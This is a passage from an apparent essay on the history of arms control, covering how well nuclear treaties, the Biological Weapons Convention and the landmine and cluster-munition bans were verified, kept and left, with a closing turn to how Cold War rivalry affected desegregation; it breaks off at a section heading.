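A missile defence can make a nuclear rival less safe. Each superpower relied on being able to strike back after an attack, so if one built a shield that could stop the other's surviving missiles, the other would need more missiles. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two defended areas, reduced to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors in each. It also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence.

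In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet planners had chosen the site largely because building in the far north would have cost more. Moscow said that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989, six years after the satellites found it, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it.

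In 1985 the Reagan administration also strained the treaty by announcing a new reading that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading.

### Inspectors, and then the 9M729 missile

By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. For 13 years their inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. Inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it or seeing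 its design.

Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia at first said it knew of no such missile, then acknowledged the missile but said its range was just under 500 km. American intelligence officials believed that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and over short distances from a mobile one. They thought Russia had done this to make the two sets of tests look like separate programmes. Russia replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

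The United States withdrew in August 2019. Its officials cited the Russian missile and complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. Putin had made a similar complaint about Russia's neighbours in 2007. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

### The American lead after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia inherited a nuclear arsenal about as large as the American one, but its economy shrank and its army decayed. For more than a decade no country came close to the United States in wealth or conventional forces. In those years Washington made two large concessions and abandoned one treaty.

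The United States made the first concession shortly before the Soviet Union broke up. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He did this without a treaty or a prior Soviet promise. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush told Americans that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat. His advisers also wanted Soviet warheads under secure control while the country was breaking up.

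The United States had kept many of these weapons to stop the invasion that Bush no longer expected, so it lost little by destroying them. But neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and Russia kept far more short-range weapons than the United States did. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* reports that an American admiral put Russia's short-range arsenal at up to 2,000 warheads in March 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists puts it at 1,477.

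Congress forced the second concession. In 1992, a year after Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests, it voted to suspend American tests for nine months and to allow only a few after that. Bush objected but signed the restriction into law, as part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. President Clinton extended the moratorium, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

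The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by the time it stopped testing, against 45 by China in its whole history. It therefore gives up little by keeping the moratorium, and perhaps gains an advantage. When Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other nations would follow and use the chance to catch up. McNamara had made much the same argument in 1963.

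Trump's order was unclear because he had addressed it to the Department of War, which does not test warheads (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called his instruction to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium (RT, *Захарова*, 2026). Later that month the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to get better at detecting small nuclear tests elsewhere.

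In December 2001, by contrast, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missiles launched by terrorists or hostile smaller states. He added that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Because of its lead, the United States gave up more than Russia by staying in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia could not afford a new national missile defence, so in practice the treaty held back only the United States. The lead also made leaving easier at first. The Soviet Union had once said that an American withdrawal would be grounds for leaving START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but Russia stayed in, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, and signed another treaty in 2002. In 2018, however,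 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

US behaviour over eleven years therefore gives some support to both predictions about a lead. The United States gave up weapons and tests that added little to its position, but refused to give up a defence that only it could build. Lower hostility may also explain the concessions, but it cannot explain the withdrawal, because relations with Moscow were also fairly good in 2001. Neither prediction accounts for Moscow's weakness, which meant the United States had less to lose whether it kept an agreement or broke one.

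### New START, from inspection to suspension

New START, which replaced START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have had nothing to count.

Each government could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each missile also had its own identifying mark, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left the factory, so that American satellites could follow them. These rules let each side check the limit while keeping most of its secrets.

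To meet the limits, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, but Russian officials complained about how it sealed them, according to TWZ, a military news site.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined the arms control talks. Russia ended its data exchanges, and the United States responded by ending its own. Washington called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

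Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have done so, at least roughly. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the State Department's finding, made without any inspections, that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024. Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number at times, but the department had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale breach.

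In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports the official U.S. reasons for not renewing the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, called Russia's larger number of short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and wanted any new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal. The unverified cuts of 1991 had left these short-range weapons in place, and the United States now cited them as a reason not to renew New START, which limited other weapons.

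*No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision, mainly because Russia had been violating the treaty and Putin's offer did not include verification. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. If she is right, the United States gave up the limits even though it was more likely than Russia to lose a short arms race. Schneider's objection is serious, but American intelligence estimated Russia's numbers in 2024 without inspectors, and a one-year extension would have left time to negotiate something better.

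### Since February 2026

The United States and Russia both have spare warheads in storage and room for them on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many they could add.

| Carrier | Extra American warheads | Extra Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400, over several years | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
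| Bombers | Up to 800, the nearest within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

At most, each deployed force would nearly double. The federation thinks this very unlikely but expects some increases. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to start reopening the sealed submarine tubes after 1 March 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that by May 2026 the United States, Britain and France had all decided to enlarge their arsenals.

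On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said that month that he knew of "no such agreement" when asked about an informal deal to keep them (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia*, 2026). In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

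On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not be binding, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the statement but noted that Xi had not repeated China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. A country needs only about ten, he said, but such a cut was "a hard thing" for him to do.

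### What 128 agreements can show about verification

Four treaties between one pair of rivals are a small sample. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, looked at 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels:

- an independent body can check compliance
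- governments report on themselves
- governments can raise concerns with each other
- there is no oversight

Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

Wan and colleagues count START and the INF Treaty as independently verified, although American and Soviet officials did the inspecting. They also list the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, which produced no inspections. The drop after the 1990s is probably real despite these labeling problems, but an American lead does not explain it, because the United States was far ahead of Russia in both decades. Political choices in Washington changed more than the balance of power did. For example, the treaty George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002 had no verification rules of its own.

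Counts of agreements cannot show that inspections make governments keep their promises, or that fewer inspections will mean more cheating, because governments choose what they sign. Suppose that 20 governments would observe a limit anyway and 20 would not. If all of the first group and two of the second sign a treaty, about 91% of the signatories (20 of 22) observe the limit and none of the non-signatories do, even though the treaty has not changed any government's behaviour.

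The effect of inspections on compliance is also hard to judge. A government with nothing to hide accepts inspectors more easily, which makes inspections look effective, but negotiators insist on inspections where they expect cheating, which does the opposite.

Russia's early compliance with New START's warhead limit is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and was already under the treaty's limits on both. The United States, with 1,800 warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, had to make cuts. Later years are better evidence, since the Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia put fewer warheads on several types of missile than they could carry in order to stay within the limits.

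Political scientists have argued for decades about whether treaties change what states do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states mostly keep treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The best-known statistical dispute concerns members of the International Monetary Fund, which can promise not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had made this promise restricted payments less. When Jana von Stein (2005) accounted for why governments make the promise, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing governments that had promised with similar ones that had not, and they still found an effect. It is unclear how far these findings apply to weapons.

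One way to reduce the problem is to look at treaties whose limits stayed in force after inspections stopped. Russia developed the 9M729 missile after INF inspections ended in 2001, which suggests that the inspections had mattered. But New START inspections stopped in 2020, and four years later Russia was still at or near the limit. The difference may have less to do with inspections than with Russia's aims. It wanted medium-range missiles but had no pressing need for more long-range warheads. The test ban, which never had inspectors, has outlasted the other three treaties.

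Treaties made the enormous reductions in American and Russian arsenals since the Cold War more predictable and easier to check. But some of the largest cuts came in 1991 without a treaty, and Russia could not have afforded to maintain the Soviet arsenal in any case. These facts weaken the claim in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that treaties allowed the reductions.

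### How treaties let governments leave

Governments sign treaties more readily if they know they can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of older treaties to see how governments might end an agreement to limit AI. Those terms mainly set out how one government can leave before the goal has been reached, and none of the treaties gives conditions under which the limits would no longer be needed.

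| Treaty | Reason a government must give | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Two years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | "Extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests | Six months |
| START, 1991 | The same | Six months |
| New START, 2010 | The same | Three months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Similar, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Twelve months |

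No nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has the strictest withdrawal terms. Under the other treaties that require a reason for withdrawal, the departing government decides for itself whether events are extraordinary, so the requirement does little to stop a government determined to leave. Other governments can refuse to recognise a withdrawal, and many still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

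The notice period matters more, because it gives the other side time to react. Six months was plenty for Russia in 2001, since a missile shield takes years to build. New START's three months would have been too short for the United States to refit its submarines, but long enough to load many of its bombers. Neither government used the treaty's withdrawal clause. Russia suspended the treaty, which its text did not provide for, and the United States let it expire, which required neither notice nor a reason.

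Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to leave an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the remaining members would have some chance of staying ahead of a rival outside the agreement that had started building one. Finke includes the right to leave mainly because such a rival might exist, and would omit it if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined.

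## Biological weapons and landmines, banned without routine inspection

American and Soviet negotiators designed their nuclear treaties around what satellites, sensors or inspectors could check. Two other arms treaties have relied largely on good faith. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to make or keep biological weapons, and the 1997 Ottawa Convention does the same for anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it on an enormous scale. Five European countries belonged to the Ottawa Convention for years, then voted publicly to leave because they feared Russia.

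### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

The US biological weapons programme dated from the Second World War and had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when President Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, whether they killed or only disabled, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He renounced toxins as well in February 1970, and the military destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

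American intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme was poor, but the United States was well ahead in biology. Until the mid-1960s, Soviet leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology was still recovering.

Nixon gave up little of military value by renouncing biological weapons. Officials who reviewed the programme in 1969 thought the weapons too slow and unpredictable for commanders to rely on, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The military chiefs wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not support them.

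The advisers also worried that weaker states would copy the American programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to show the world that a cheap weapon could kill as many people as an expensive one. Many countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal could afford a biological one. If they built one, the United States would lose some of the advantage its wealth gave it.

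The government also faced pressure at home. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army site that had been testing nerve gas. The accident drew attention to the biological weapons programme as well as the chemical one, and protesters were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could answer some of this criticism by giving up biological weapons. He kept the chemical weapons stockpile, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

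### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It allows research for defence and medicine, so the same laboratory work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

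The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials could accept this because they had already decided to give up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. White House tapes recorded Nixon dismissing the convention as silly around the time his government signed it.

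### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union enlarged its programme soon after signing. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to develop medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, later said it employed about 30,000 people in the late 1980s, and that the defence and agriculture ministries employed roughly as many again on related work. His figures are hard to check, but other defectors and visiting foreign experts confirmed that the programme was huge.

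The Soviet leadership acted partly because Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior figure in the Academy of Sciences, had persuaded it that Western biology was pulling ahead and that the gap could become a military danger. He and his colleagues also gained from the argument, because military money paid for research in genetics, a field Lysenko had suppressed.

Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Alibek said he did too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found abandoned buildings. The United States had given the Soviet Union some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA officials had kept a small stock of toxin despite Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American ambassador, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he is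 right, American counter-intelligence helped provoke Soviet violations of the convention.

Low military value cannot fully explain Nixon's choice, because the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal and pursued biological weapons anyway. Soviet leaders thought they were behind, distrusted their rival, and ran a closed country where they could hide thousands of scientists. A free press and a suspicious Congress would have made it much harder for Nixon to cheat in secret.

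### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the admission of 1992

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security police, took away hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples that later helped show that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores.

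The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but could not prove its suspicions, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation of tainted meat plausible. The convention gave no one the right to inspect. Meselson investigated in person in the 1990s and concluded that the military laboratory was to blame. Soviet secrecy had protected the government from scrutiny by the victims as well as by the United States, much as American secrecy had protected Washington from scrutiny by people downwind of the Nevada tests.

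In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it only in private, because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and banned offensive work. He also said that the military had caused the outbreak, and that year Russia improved the pensions of the victims' families.

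Yeltsin then agreed to let British and American experts visit suspect sites, but the Russian military never opened its laboratories to them, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. In 2021 the State Department said that Russia still had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### The rejected protocol

Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected cheating. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

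Both complaints had some merit. A small secret laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile base, and inspectors would have had trouble telling defensive research from offensive research. But the United States also had more to hide than most members, because it had the largest biotechnology industry and a growing biodefence programme. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that some of its secret biodefence projects had come close to the limits of what the convention allowed. The American lead, which had made the weapons easy to give up in 1969, was by then making inspection harder to accept.

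The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

### The Ottawa Convention

Talks on landmines had produced only modest limits by the mid-1990s. Governments held them under a UN agreement on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to return in 14 months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada and other small and middle powers then worked outside the consensus system with campaigners. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

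The United States took part in the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, mainly for the mines that helped defend South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas also stayed out. The countries that stayed out have most of the world's strongest armies, and several of them expect to fight a land war against a neighbour.

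Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though many have needed extensions for clearance. They report on their own compliance each year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but there are no routine inspections. Campaigners do much of the checking. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published an annual survey since 1999. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this work "civil society-based verification" and says it is no substitute for a formal inspection regime.

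The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles. According to ICBL-CMC, 94 members have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have stockpiles. Russia, which never joined, may have over 20 million mines.

Governments also came to use landmines less, although that is harder to credit to the treaty. ICBL-CMC found that four governments outside the treaty (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) and one member, Ukraine, used mines between mid-2024 and October 2025. Thailand also accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of using them, which Cambodia denied. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, laid mines in at least ten member countries.

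The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, and in 2022 it promised not to use them outside Korea. It broke with the export policy in late 2024, when President Biden sent some to Ukraine. It had come close to following the mine ban treaty for three decades, but because it had refused to sign, it could reverse its policy without giving notice.

Casualties fell and then rose again. The annual surveys recorded about 25 a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. In 2025, 6,929 were recorded, or 19 a day, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These numbers include victims of homemade mines and of other explosives left over from wars, and researchers miss many cases. The end of several civil wars probably explains part of the early fall.

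The recent rise in casualties is weak evidence of whether members keep their promises. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined, accounted for just over half of the casualties in 2025. Many people in member countries also step on mines that soldiers or rebels laid long ago. Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, but *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, puts the latest total at 65 states and other areas, including suspected cases. It also notes that members cleared or released less land in 2025 than the year before.

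### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland followed on 1 April. All five parliaments voted to leave by large majorities.

| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Exit took effect |
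|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, with 2 abstentions (16 April) | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, with 3 abstentions (8 May) | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 of 101 members in favour (4 June) | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18 (19 June) | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15, with 3 abstentions (lower house, 25 June) | 20 February 2026 |

Latvia's vote was the most divided in the Baltics, and all 14 opponents came from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported no votes against withdrawal in Lithuania. The politicians were responding to a fear that most of their voters shared. Sytas (2025), in *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*, noted that the five withdrawing countries were the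 only members of both the European Union and NATO that border Russia.

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently said they could manage without landmines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons were more effective, that mines did little against armoured troops, and that guarding minefields would take too many soldiers. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no need to leave the treaty banning landmines. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider the mines critical.

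In the three months between Merilo's assessment and the ministers' statement, Trump returned to office and briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine, which may have made America's allies less sure of its help. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat and wanted to prepare for changes. In Latvia, the head of parliament's foreign affairs committee said leaving the convention would give the army "room for manoeuvre", according to Saeima's *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2025). These governments reclaimed a weapon that their own commanders had rated as minor, mainly because they no longer wanted to rule anything out, whereas Lamberth and Scharre expect states to keep the weapons their armies value most.

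Poland and Finland intend to manufacture millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) warned of the danger to civilians. Estonian legislators have introduced a bill to lift their country's ban on transferring mines (Riigikogu, *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*).

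### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a country that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. At a press conference at UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, a speaker said the other five could leave lawfully because none of them was at war.

In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the landmine treaty until the end of its war with Russia. Its lawyers pointed out that when Ukraine joined, it was relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it. They argued that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes justify suspension under general treaty law.

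ICBL-CMC replies that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and that an invasion is exactly the kind of circumstance they meant. This seems legally right. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that several governments have lodged objections. But Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and no objecting government has offered Ukraine a replacement for mines. Nobody can enforce the war clause, which binds governments when keeping their promise is most dangerous.

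### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only later, when civilians find them. In November 2006, governments could not agree to negotiate a ban in the same talks that had failed on landmines, where decisions required consensus. Norway then invited willing governments to meet in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to complete a treaty by the end of 2008. These negotiations became known as the Oslo Process.

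Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final talks in Dublin. The rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which MAG says was inspired by the mine ban. American allies secured a clause that lets them fight alongside countries that still use the weapons.

No single government could veto the result, which is why some governments want to use the same method for autonomous weapons. But a government that loses a vote can refuse to join, and the United States, Russia and China did. The method produces a strict rule, but most of the countries that accept it have little need for the weapon, and it leaves them to shame the others into complying.

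Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, less than two weeks before the joint statement on landmines. The government said it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which had used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine. Lithuania had accepted a limit that its likely enemy and its closest allies did not observe, as Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the ban.

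### Secret cheating and open exit

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention because membership let it avoid blame while other governments went on disarming, and complaints could go only to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. Estonia, by contrast, announced that it was withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. Estonia (2025) told the other members that it had notified all of them and the Security Council, and had followed the treaty's procedure in full. Estonia's withdrawal notice, circulated by the United Nations (2025), gave the "deteriorated security situation" as the reason.

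Differences between the weapons explain some of this. A minefield deters only invaders who know or suspect it is there, so Estonia would gain little from a secret one. The Soviet biological weapons programme could go unnoticed among ordinary medical laboratories. The kind of government also matters, since a democracy that wants a million mines needs a budget, suppliers and a change in the law.

Leaving a treaty openly damages trust less than secretly violating it. Other governments had at least six months to object to the landmine withdrawals or change their own plans, and they can still believe the members that remain. The Soviet deception lasted nearly 20 years and left doubts about Russia that visits in the 1990s failed to settle. But an open exit is easier to imitate. Finland followed two weeks after four ministers jointly announced their intention to leave, although it had joined the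 other Nordic countries in reaffirming the treaty only six months earlier.

### How many of the members that stayed are under threat?

Of the Ottawa Convention's 166 members, 161 did not leave, and Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162. Most of these countries have shown no interest in rebuilding the landmine stockpiles they destroyed. If rivalry always defeated restraint, we would expect many more members to have left.

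Most of the 162 have never faced a threat like Russia, though. In early 2025 eight members shared a land border with Russia, counting Kaliningrad. Of the seven besides Belarus, Russia's ally, five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended its obligations, and only Norway remains fully committed. A wider definition of threat would add a few more members, such as Moldova, which has stayed despite Russian troops in a breakaway region. Lebanon joined although Israel, a far stronger neighbour outside the treaty, had recently invaded it. But mines would be little use against Israel's air force, and Lebanon has many to clear from its own land.

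Norway is the best evidence that a threatened government can keep such a promise. Like the five, it is a NATO member, and its foreign minister publicly regretted Finland's decision. But its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, away from its main cities. Norway also has an unusual stake in these treaties because it hosted the final negotiations on the mine ban and started the process that led to the ban on cluster munitions.

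## Whether rivalry has improved or worsened the treatment of citizens

A government that stops mistreating its own people may become stronger, even though it can't expect a rival to concede anything in return. During the Cold War, American officials argued that racial segregation was losing the country support abroad. In the world wars, governments that needed millions of soldiers taxed the rich far more heavily than before. These cases are the best historical evidence that competition between states can reduce injustice, but there is also evidence that governments under threat become more repressive.

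### Segregation as a foreign policy problem

In the late 1940s, laws across the American South kept black and white people apart in schools, trains and restaurants. Foreign newspapers reported on segregation and lynchings while Washington was trying to persuade people in Asia, Africa and Latin America that democracy was better than communism. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) uses State Department records to argue that the embarrassment this caused was an important reason the Truman administration supported civil rights.

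In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court later ruled school segregation unconstitutional. The department told the justices that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly countries doubt American sincerity. It quoted nearly two pages from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage had grown over the previous six years and that foreign critics singled out segregated schools. The lawyers also described how businesses in Washington refused food and lodging to dark-skinned foreign officials, then served them after learning they were not Americans.

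The department had made similar arguments since 1948 in cases about house sales, railway dining cars and universities, and the side it supported had won each time. Within an hour of the Court's decision in *Brown* in May 1954, the government's foreign broadcaster, Voice of America, sent the news to Eastern Europe. The American consul in Dakar reported that school segregation had done more than anything else to lower his country's standing among Africans there.

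Historians disagree about how much the administration cared. Barton Bernstein argued that staff lawyers pushed for the briefs and their superiors merely went along. Dudziak replies that the attorney general signed the first brief, which was unusual, and that his successor took part in the oral argument in the dining-car case. Officials might also have wanted desegregation for moral reasons and used the Cold War as a convenient argument. Dudziak's best evidence against this possibility is the many State Department documents in which diplomats worried about the problem among themselves, when they had no court to persuade.

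She does not claim that foreign policy was the only motive. Truman also wanted black votes, and some officials believed in racial equality. She also does not claim to know what motivated the justices, whose opinion did not mention the Cold War. The administration could support the cases only because black families and the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, had brought them.

To improve its image, the country needed a change that foreigners could see, even if the schools stayed the same. In 1955 the Court allowed school districts to desegregate gradually, and Dudziak notes that this delay was compatible with foreign policy needs. She later wrote that the Court's original ruling against school segregation helped the American image whether or not desegregation followed. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with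 white children.

### Anticommunism against the civil rights movement

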